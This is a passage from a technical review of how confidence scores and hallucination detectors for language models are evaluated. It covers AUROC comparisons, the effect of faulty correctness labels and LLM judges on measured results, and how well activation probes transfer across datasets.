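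Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can still fail badly. Deng and colleagues found that the confidence stated by two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53 on TriviaQA and CoQA, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Perplexity scored 0.63 to 0.65 and semantic entropy 0.69 to 0.71.

#### Combining stated confidence with repeated sampling

Wang and Zhang compare 24 methods, using more recent models and more ways of asking. The table gives average AUROCs for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, calculated from Wang and Zhang's results for each model.

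| Method | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, one reply | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, five samples | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.79 |

SelfCheckGPT checks the chosen answer against the other samples. SteerConf asks the question under several prompts, some encouraging caution and others confidence. Its score is high only if the model's stated confidence is high and changes little between prompts, and the answer is the same each time.

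A single reply listing several candidate answers with their probabilities did as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA and slightly better on CoQA, with much less computation. Combining stated confidence with repeated sampling did better still. The two seem to complement each other, since a model may state high confidence in an answer that it changes on the next attempt.

These rankings are less certain than the averages suggest. The agreement methods all scored the same set of answers, but the methods that prompt the model for its confidence produced their own, so the AUROCs were calculated on slightly different sets of right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy also used only five samples here, compared with ten in Kuhn and colleagues' test and 20 in Lin and colleagues', and agreement scores generally improved with more samples. GPT-5-mini made only about 20 to 35 errors on 500 CoQA questions,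 so an AUROC near 0.7 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction.

The best method also varied by model. SteerConf worked best for the Qwen models, and candidate probabilities with repeated sampling for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-5-mini, asking for two candidates and combining five samples gave the best AUROC. SteerConf was poorly calibrated for this model, probably because GPT-5-mini lowered its confidence too much when a prompt encouraged caution.

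#### Where the ranking stands

Semantic entropy is no longer the clear leader among untrained scores, though it and other scores that compare samples by meaning remain strong choices for older and smaller models. For recent models, the best results on TriviaQA and CoQA come from methods that make the model weigh alternatives or that combine its stated confidence with repeated answers. There is less evidence for Natural Questions because Wang and Zhang did not include it, but Yao and colleagues found that, for the Qwen3 models, asking the model for its confidence and measuring agreement among its answers performed similarly on that dataset.

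AUROCs from different papers aren't a reliable way to rank confidence scores, because the models, prompts and marking rules differ. For example, reported AUROCs for semantic entropy on TriviaQA range from 0.70 to 0.83. A comparison is informative only when the scores are tested on the same model and questions, and preferably the same answers.

### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement scores work because many wrong answers vary between samples. A model that has not learned a fact may guess differently each time. These scores miss errors that a model repeats in every sample, which can come from a learned falsehood, an outdated fact or a consistent misreading of a passage.

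*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. In its test, the model produces one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, then 15 more by random sampling. An error is self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all 16 mean the same thing. Whether an error meets this definition depends on the number of samples, because an answer with a probability of 95% has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 random samples (0.95¹⁵).

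Such errors limit how high AUROC can go. Kuhn and colleagues' averages imply that for at least 23% of the CoQA questions OPT answered wrongly, the sampled answers all had the same meaning. These questions have the lowest possible count of meanings, so each can at best tie with a rightly answered question, and a tie counts as half. The count's AUROC therefore could not exceed 1 − 0.23/2, or about 0.89, even if it ranked every other error correctly. Token probabilities could help separate some of the tied answers, but a confident error can also have high token probabilities.

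Confidence scores partly separate right from wrong answers on TriviaQA. P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.69 in the test reported in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), and other scores have exceeded 0.8 elsewhere, whereas a score independent of correctness would get about 0.5. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it suggests that uncertainty and correctness are largely independent on TriviaQA because a model may be equally confident in right and wrong answers. Only some errors are confident ones, and their share probably differs between models.

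Sampling more answers would not expose an error that the model makes every time, but rewording the question might, if the error depends on the phrasing. The benefit was small in Wang and Zhang's tests, where SPUQ, a method that compares answers to reworded questions, had an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.76 for semantic entropy. Asking the model to judge its own answer provides different evidence, but a model that has learned a falsehood may also judge it to be true.

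Another option is to compare the answer with one from a different model. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker second model provided useful extra information. The comparison can expose an error that only one model has learned, but not a falsehood that both learned from similar training text.

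## How marking errors change the measured results

AUROC is calculated from labels that mark each answer right or wrong, so labelling errors change the result. Errors unrelated to the confidence scores under test move every score's AUROC towards 0.5, the value for guessing. Other errors fall mostly on answers that one score rates as doubtful, and these can give a useless score a higher AUROC than a good one.

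### Errors unrelated to the confidence score

Let *A* be the true AUROC. Suppose a fraction *a* of the answers marked right are really wrong, and a fraction *b* of the answers marked wrong are really right. Pairing each answer marked wrong with each answer marked right gives four kinds of pair.

| Answer marked wrong is really | Answer marked right is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked wrong has the higher uncertainty |
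|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) | *A* |
| Right | Wrong | *ba* | 1 − *A* |
| Right | Right | *b*(1 − *a*) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *b*)*a* | 0.5 |

The last two rows are coin tosses and add nothing above 0.5. The first two give

measured AUROC − 0.5 = [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*] × (*A* − 0.5) = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (*A* − 0.5).

The derivation assumes that right answers marked wrong have the same distribution of uncertainty scores as other right answers, and that wrong answers marked right have the same distribution as other wrong answers.

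The relation was known from research on training with faulty labels, such as *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019). *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives a longer version of it for confidence scores. The paper describes AUROC under such errors as "noisy but unbiased", which is misleading because its own derivation shows that AUROC moves towards 0.5. The order of the AUROC scores still stays the same if *a* + *b* is below 1 and the test has enough questions.

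Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.85, and faulty answer keys cause the marking rule to reject right answers to 3% of all questions. How much this distorts the measured AUROC depends on how many real errors the model makes.

| Model's true accuracy | Questions marked wrong | Share of those that are really right (*b*) | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 6% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 23% | 13% | 0.80 |
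| 90% | 13% | 23% | 0.77 |
| 95% | 8% | 38% | 0.72 |
| 99% | 4% | 75% | 0.59 |

The same 3% rate of marking errors hardly changes the AUROC measured for a weak model, but it makes a good AUROC look mediocre for a strong one. Someone who tested each new model on the same questions could conclude that confidence scores were getting worse when only the share of correct answers among those marked wrong had grown. Measured differences between AUROCs also shrink. At 95% accuracy, for example, true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 would be measured as 0.72 and 0.69.

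Accepting wrong answers distorts the measured AUROC most for models with low accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' test, OPT got only 9% of its Natural Questions answers right. If a rule also accepted wrong answers to 3% of the questions, a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.76. For a model with 95% accuracy, the same 3% would lower it only to 0.84.

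### A hand-checked part of TriviaQA

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) provide data in *ECUASn* that can test this prediction. They gave seven models the same TriviaQA questions and marked the answers both automatically and by hand. The automatic procedure accepted any answer that contained an entry from the key, and otherwise asked Gemini 3 Flash whether the answer meant the same as an entry.

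Three kinds of question were removed from a random sample before marking. Some had typing errors that made them ambiguous. Others, such as who was the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final, had answers that change over time. The rest had nonsense or offensive messages in the answer key.

The paper describes drawing 450 questions but keeping 455 after removals. The figure of 455 is almost certainly right, because every model's answer contained an entry from the key on 256 questions, and the researchers reviewed the answers to the other 199. A reported error rate of 3.7% also fits 17 errors in 455 questions but no whole number of errors in 450. The original sample must therefore have been larger than 455, and the number of questions removed is unknown.

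Each model had three confidence scores, making 21 combinations of model and score: the probability of its answer, its judgement of whether the answer was true, and a confidence stated as a number. Hand marking lowered the error rate in all 21, so the automatic labels were too harsh overall. It also moved AUROC further from 0.5 in all 21, as the formula predicts, including the one case where the score ranked answers worse than chance and AUROC fell from 0.45 to 0.43.

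The comparison between a weaker model, Qwen3.5 9B, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is close to the worked example. For each model, the automatic labels wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted, and the difference was about 3% of the model's answers.

| | Qwen3.5 9B, automatic | Qwen3.5 9B, by hand | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
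| AUROC, answer probability | 0.911 | 0.923 | 0.687 | 0.729 |
| AUROC, own judgement | 0.871 | 0.889 | 0.597 | 0.700 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.686 | 0.780 |

The average gain from better labels was 0.01 for Qwen and 0.08 for Gemini. (The error rates in the table are for the first two scores. Asking for a stated confidence required a different prompt, with which Gemini's error rate fell from 7.3% to 3.7%.)

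For Gemini's stated confidence, the number of errors fell from 33 to 17. If the automatic labels had only marked 16 correct answers as wrong, the formula would lower the true 0.78 to 0.64, somewhat below the measured 0.69. With so few errors, chance could easily explain the difference.

Better labels also changed which score ranked first, though less often than the paper's description of greatly different rankings suggests. The score with the highest AUROC changed for two of the seven models. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the automatic labels had produced a near tie. The other was Ministral-3-8B, where the AUROC of the model's own judgement rose from 0.807 to 0.895 and overtook that of its answer probability, which rose from 0.864 to 0.880. Both scores applied to the same answers, so labelling errors unrelated to the scores should have reduced each AUROC's margin above 0.5 by the same proportion.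 The automatic labels' errors on Ministral were therefore probably related to one of the scores.

The winner changed for five of the seven models when measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve (the accuracy-rejection curve with errors in place of accuracy). That count is less trustworthy because several of the wins were by only 0.001, and one reported area for Ministral, 0.673, is larger than the worst possible ranking could produce at its error rate of 23.1%.

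Estienne and colleagues' own measure, ECUAS, can be even more sensitive to wrong labels. It averages the penalty for relying on a system across users who differ in how much they mind discarding an answer. In its strictest version, a right answer with confidence *q* receives a penalty of 1 − *q*, and a wrong one receives an extra −ln(1 − *q*). A right answer with a confidence of 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.01, but 4.6 if the marker rejects it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence, hand marking reduced the average penalty from 0.465 to 0.185.

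### Errors related to the confidence score

Marking errors can raise the measured AUROC of a score based on answer length, even if the score doesn't detect wrong answers. Suppose 50 answers are right and 50 are wrong, and each group is half long sentences and half short phrases. Length then carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5.

A marking rule that judges short answers perfectly but rejects every long one would accept 25 answers, all short, and reject 75, of which 50 are long. If longer answers count as more uncertain, the 50 long answers all rank above the accepted ones, and the other 25 rejected answers tie with the accepted ones. Length then has a measured AUROC of (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83. An uncertainty score with a true AUROC of 0.80 and no connection to length would have a measured AUROC of only 0.70, because a third of the rejected answers are right.

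Real marking rules and uncertainty scores both have this weakness, since long answers tend to fail ROUGE-L and to have low probabilities. Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters with four models of about 7 billion parameters, eight uncertainty scores and seven types of marking rule. Their questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, so the answers were longer than the answer keys.

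Longer answers had much lower probabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.9. They also did worse under ROUGE-L, with correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 depending on the cut-off. An LLM judge's verdicts had almost no correlation with length. When the researchers used length as an uncertainty score, it was competitive with the actual uncertainty methods under the word-overlap rules but ranked last under the judges.

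Four people marked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to test which marking rules can be trusted. A third of the answers were to questions from TriviaQA and a third to questions from NQ-open. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between each rule and the four people. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the same order, and the rule here requires all of them.

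| Marking rule | TriviaQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.1 | 0.41 to 0.47 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| AlignScore | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| LLM judge | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Another person | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

The last three automatic rules also ranked the uncertainty scores more consistently, which is good evidence for preferring them when answers are sentences. This evidence doesn't cover faulty answer keys, because the guidelines required people to compare each answer with the reference and ignore what they knew themselves.

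An uncertainty score and a marking rule can both be affected by things other than length. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as one example, since they might raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the answer key. An LLM judge could make a score from the same model look better than it is, because the model would accept the same falsehoods in both roles.

Researchers can also deliberately choose a marking rule that favours a particular method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) showed that choosing rules to help one method at a time could improve that method's chance of reaching the top three.

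### What happened when a judge replaced ROUGE-L

*The Illusion of Progress* makes the comparison on NQ-open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, all without supporting texts. It tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and labels their answers first with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and then with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

The headline result, a drop of up to 45.9% in AUROC, is a relative figure that unusually divides the drop by the new, lower score instead of the original. It comes from Mistral on NQ-open, where the AUROC of perplexity, an uncertainty score based on token probabilities, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a drop of 0.268, or 31% of the original score.

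The table gives the AUROC under ROUGE-L labels, then under the judge's labels, when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Score | Mistral, NQ-open | Mistral, TriviaQA | Llama, NQ-open | Llama, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85, 0.58 | 0.84, 0.63 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.83 |
| Answer length | 0.93, 0.63 | 0.93, 0.67 | 0.83, 0.62 | 0.76, 0.69 |

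Under ROUGE-L, answer length beat both other scores for Mistral and for Llama on NQ-open. On SQuAD, Mistral's answer length scored 0.86 under ROUGE-L and 0.62 under the judge. Semantic entropy held up fairly well when the labels changed from ROUGE-L to the judge's, and both it and perplexity improved for Llama on TriviaQA.

Marking errors unrelated to perplexity can't explain Mistral's results. ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of its NQ-open answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were correct. Unrelated errors on that scale would have lowered perplexity's score from 0.58 to about 0.56, rather than raising it to 0.85.

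The 0.85 may not reflect the normal use of perplexity, which treats lower perplexity as a sign that an answer is correct. For Mistral, longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, and ROUGE-L rejected long answers, so perplexity should do worse than chance under those labels. Yet none of the AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, the level of chance. The researchers may have reversed any score below 0.5. If so, the largest drop shows how badly ROUGE-L distorts results, but not how much perplexity's performance fell.

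#### The human check

Three people marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-open answers, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.80. The published figures are consistent with 70 of the answers being false. ROUGE-L and the judge each flagged 67 of these, but ROUGE-L also flagged 100 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. Agreement with the human verdict had a kappa of 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for the judge.

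The researchers selected answers to highlight cases where the two rules disagreed, which makes the error rates higher than usual even for a good rule. The result supports the judge over ROUGE-L for this model's answers, but the judge's 24 false alarms are a reason to check its labels too.

#### Whether length is a real warning sign

Length still had some predictive value when the judge marked the answers. With five solved examples in the prompt, its AUROC for Mistral on TriviaQA was 0.73, better than perplexity (0.64) and close to semantic entropy (0.77). For Llama on the same questions, its AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.85 for semantic entropy. The claim that length can rival complex methods therefore holds much better for Mistral than for Llama.

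A model that doesn't know a name may write a longer answer instead, so part of the signal from answer length is probably genuine. Part may come from the test counting refusals as hallucinations, since a refusal is usually longer than a name. Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-open questions when it was given solved examples. Valjakka and colleagues also found that judges make more mistakes on long answers.

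One experiment isolates the fault in ROUGE-L. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, adding words but no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-open rose from 0.852, the same value as for perplexity, to 0.964.

### When the judge resembles the detector

Using a judge instead of word overlap to mark answers removes most of the length problem but can create another problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset called TRIVIA+ to show how large this second problem can be.

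TRIVIA+ takes its questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three other datasets, covering web searches, medical documents and reasoning about paragraphs. Each question comes with a reference text, and the labels record whether that text supports the answer, so a true statement that the text doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. To collect more hallucinations, TRIVIA+ includes only questions on which a large commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. Two other models then answered the same questions. Of the 3,224 answers, 35% were unfaithful to the text.

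Chen and colleagues tested several hallucination detectors against the human labels and then against deliberately worse labels. The table gives each detector's F1 score for flagging hallucinations.

| Labels used for the test | Language model with three examples | SelfCheckGPT | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| An LLM judge's labels | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
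| Human labels, 15% flipped at random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Human labels, with one or more annotators' dissenting votes | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Randomly flipping labels lowered every result and nearly erased the differences between detectors. The LLM judge's labels raised every result, although about a quarter of those labels were wrong. The first detector gained most because its prompt was the judge's prompt with three examples added, so it repeated many of the judge's mistakes. With only the judge's labels, the problem would have seemed nearly solved and one detector clearly best, but when scored against human labels, the three detectors performed similarly and had plenty of room for improvement.

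These figures don't transfer directly to AUROC or to closed-book tests. But the same overlap could occur when a model is asked whether its own answer is true and a related model then marks that answer.

### Remedies and their costs

#### A human-checked sample

The most direct remedy is to have people check the labels on a sample of answers marked right and a separate sample of answers marked wrong. For a model with 95% accuracy in the earlier example, a single random sample of 100 answers would contain only about eight marked wrong, too few to estimate *b*.

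With estimates of *a* and *b*, researchers can reverse the formula:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The correction is imprecise when *b* is large. Suppose people check 100 answers marked wrong and find that 38 are right. The true *b* could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 48%, so a measured AUROC of 0.72 could correspond to a true value from 0.81 to 0.92. The formula also works only if the marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores. Researchers can test this by comparing the scores of wrongly rejected answers with those of other right answers.

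For strong models, it is better to check every answer marked wrong and correct the labels. In a test of 1,000 questions, the model in the example would have only 80 such answers, and checking them would show that 50 were real errors. A model with 50% accuracy would require 530 checks, but checking matters less for such a model. Estienne and colleagues kept the work manageable by skipping questions on which every model's answer matched the key, which risked missing a few wrong answers that happened to contain an accepted name.

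Human markers also make mistakes. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and the builders collected up to six labels per sentence to compensate. Short closed-book answers are easier to mark, but finding an error in the answer key requires looking up the facts as well as comparing the model's answer with the key.

#### Several marking rules

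Reporting AUROC under more than one marking rule shows whether a result depends on how the answers were marked. Word-overlap rules take very little computation to add, unlike judges. The rules need to differ in kind. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and word-overlap F1 all penalise long answers, so a score that does best under all three has only weak support.

Where a judge model is too expensive, researchers can use ROUGE-L recall, which doesn't penalize long answers and agreed with people far better than ordinary ROUGE-L in Santilli and colleagues' check. However, a model can pass by listing several candidate answers, one of which is right. If researchers do use a judge, it is sensible to choose one from a different developer than the model under test. Choosing the main marking rule before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking the one that makes their method look best.

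#### Length as a baseline

Answer length takes almost no computation, so comparisons of scores should include it. If length performs well with word-overlap labels but poorly with a judge's labels, the word-overlap labels are probably at fault. If it performs well with labels that people have checked, it is a real signal, and a more complicated score should be expected to outperform it.

Researchers can also calculate AUROC separately for short and long answers. A score that works only because it tracks length will lose most of its advantage within each group. This takes no extra marking, but each group needs a fair number of errors, and the strongest models make few errors on these datasets.

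## Confidence predictors trained on these datasets, and whether they transfer

Researchers can use correctness labels to train a confidence score as well as to test one. They fit a small classifier on a few thousand labelled answers to predict, from a language model's internal state, whether an answer is right. These classifiers often beat untrained scores on new questions from the same dataset. They usually do much worse on a different dataset, and researchers still disagree about why.

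### How researchers train a probe

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as its input. Training and testing one takes five steps:

1. The model answers several thousand questions.
2. A marking rule labels each answer right or wrong.
3. Software records the activations at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer.
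4. Researchers fit the classifier to the labels.
5. They measure its AUROC on questions held out from training.

The classifier is often a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an answer is right as

1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. Fitting changes only *w* and *b*, and leaves the language model as it was.

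Marking errors affect both a probe's training labels and its test labels. If a marking rule rejects long answers, the probe can learn to flag long answers as wrong, and doing so will raise its test score because the same rule marks the test answers.

### Results within one dataset

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on up to 10,000 closed-book TriviaQA answers and tested them on another 10,000. The models answered in free text, and the researchers left out refusals. They compared probes at several tokens, including those of the exact answer ("Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city"), with scores that require no training.

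| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B-Instruct | AUROC, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer (untrained) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| P(True) (untrained) | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The location of the probe mattered a great deal for Mistral but little for Llama. Part of Mistral's gain could come from how the researchers located the exact answer in each reply. If the reply contained an accepted answer, software found it by matching the answer key, and if not, a language model picked out the answer. Right and wrong answers therefore went through different procedures, and a probe might detect small differences in where the selected text ended. Using the language model for every reply would rule this out.

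Probes may also be poor at detecting errors that a model repeats. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained more probes to recognise different patterns in the answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples. The probes were trained to separate each pattern from all the others, so these scores don't directly measure how well a probe detects repeated errors.

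In tests by Yao and colleagues, training a probe helped less on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the best probe had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92 for the two Qwen3 models, about 0.11 to 0.12 higher than asking the model whether its answer was false. On Natural Questions, it reached 0.83 for both models, only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than asking. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the difference.

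### From TriviaQA to arithmetic, stories and code

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor on TriviaQA and tested it on very different tasks. They called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. A 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They retrained the whole language model along with an added output, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the language model unchanged.

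P(IK) depends only on the question, so it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The AUROCs below measure how well P(IK) separated questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time from the rest.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (completing a story passage) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
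| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither version was trained on GSM8K, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.75 shows that more varied training can help on a new task. The high figure for arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because long sums are visibly harder than short ones.

Calibration transferred worse than ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The predictor trained on TriviaQA scored 0.43 on LAMBADA because it gave low probabilities to nearly every question, including those the model could answer. On arithmetic it scored 0.19, compared with 0.04 when the predictor was trained on all four tasks. A user who chose a cut-off on trivia questions would therefore reject many good answers on other tasks, even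 one where the ranking was excellent.

### Between question-answering datasets

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, the lowest token score in the exact answer. They beat it most clearly when transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as the closed-book factual sets TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies. The results are therefore weak evidence for a single internal signal of truth that works across all tasks.

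Two choices made even these results look better than a user could expect. The researchers reversed any AUROC below 0.5, so a probe that ranked answers backwards and scored 0.40 counted as 0.60. They also chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which requires labelled answers from that dataset.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, proposed training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so that training needs no answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy and trained a probe to predict whether it was high or low. The trained probe uses the activations from a single answer, so it doesn't require sampling ten.

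They compared semantic entropy probes with ordinary probes trained on correctness, using TriviaQA, NQ-open, SQuAD and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds' average AUROCs differed by at most 0.03 for every model. On datasets the probes weren't trained on, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.08 to 0.11 higher for short answers and 0.02 and 0.06 higher for full sentences. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still did better than either kind of probe.

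The paper describes this test inconsistently. In the text, the probe is trained on one dataset and tested on the other three, but in a figure caption, it is trained on three and tested on the fourth. The second setup is easier because the probe sees more varied questions during training.

Later work casts doubt on the advantage of semantic entropy probes. Suresh and colleagues trained a detector on correctness labels, using input from every layer of the model. Across 20 pairs of training and test datasets, its AUROC was 15% to 45% higher than the semantic entropy probes', depending on the model. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a 45% gain requires a starting value below 0.69. The semantic entropy probes were therefore probably close to chance on many pairs.

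Relative gains can hide how weak a detector is, and Suresh and colleagues list absolute figures for only one transfer target, a set of questions about cities and countries. For Llama-7B, their detector had an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on Natural Questions when it was trained on the same dataset. On the city questions, it reached only 0.57 after training on TriviaQA and 0.56 after training on Natural Questions. Those scores are too low to be much use, although the paper concludes that the detector remains reliable on unfamiliar questions.

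### From other datasets to CoQA

Deng and colleagues held out one of seven benchmarks at a time and trained detectors on the same model's answers to the other six. When they held out CoQA, the training data included TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions, along with mathematics, coding and tool use. The table gives the AUROC on the held-out benchmark.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B, CoQA | Qwen3.5-35B, TriviaQA | Qwen3.5-35B, CoQA |
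|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (untrained) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA, trained on correctness | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| CHORD, trained on correctness | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes the activations for an answer as input. It did slightly better than the semantic entropy probe in all four columns, so this test doesn't support the claim that semantic entropy is the better training target. Neither method beat semantic entropy computed from samples.

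Deng and colleagues' detector, CHORD, did much better. It splits the activations from several layers and tokens into blocks and learns from the relations between them. Its AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 on CoQA is strong evidence that a trained detector can work on an unfamiliar reading test. Because the training mixture was so varied, it is weaker evidence that a detector trained only on closed-book questions would transfer to CoQA. This version of CoQA also used only the first question about each passage, so no errors came from losing track of a conversation.

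Transfer between models is a separate problem. When Deng and colleagues tested detectors on a model family absent from training, SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe fell almost to chance, while CHORD averaged 0.80. They did not change the model and the benchmark at the same time, although someone reusing a detector on a new chatbot would often have to change both.

### Why transfer is poor

#### Subject, answer type and length

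A probe can do well on TriviaQA by learning which kinds of question the model gets wrong. In the first table, the probes at the end of the question, before the model had started its answer, achieved 74% (Mistral) and 82% (Llama) of the best probe's margin above 0.5. That may partly reflect whether the model has stored the particular fact, and partly cruder patterns, such as questions about old British television being hard, which would be useless on medical questions.

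Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate a model's knowledge from the general difficulty of a question by comparing two models trained on different text, using TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK), the predicted probability that it knows the answer, was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on questions that only B got right. Model B averaged 0.48 on the questions that only B got right and 0.41 on those that only A got right. The predictor therefore captured something specific to each model, but the effect was small.

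A more direct test of the topic explanation comes from Yao and colleagues, who removed information about the question from the activations. Let *q* be the activations at the end of the question and *a* those at the end of the answer. They subtracted the part of *a* that points in the same direction as *q*, leaving

*a* − (*a*·*q* / *q*·*q*) *q*.

They trained detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions together, then tested them on BioASQ. Each cell below gives two AUROCs on BioASQ, the first after training on BioASQ and the second after training on the three general datasets.

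| Model | Answer activations (SAPLMA) | Question direction removed | Question direction removed, question activations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76, 0.59 | 0.75, 0.72 | 0.81, 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.79, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.83, 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82, 0.55 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.86, 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.83, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.86, 0.74 |

The comparison with SAPLMA is confounded because the newer method also selects its layers and activations differently. The last two columns are easier to compare. Adding the question's activations helped every model when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but hurt every model when they came from different datasets. This is good evidence that probes rely on features of the question that don't transfer to other datasets.

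The probes may not be relying on a question's subject, because its wording also reveals the type of answer. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which Kossen and colleagues suspect gave their probes a shortcut. Probes on even the early layers of Llama-2-7B predicted semantic entropy very well on BioASQ, probably because recognising a yes-or-no question was enough to predict low entropy. Testing the yes-or-no questions separately would show how much of the transfer problem comes from answer type.

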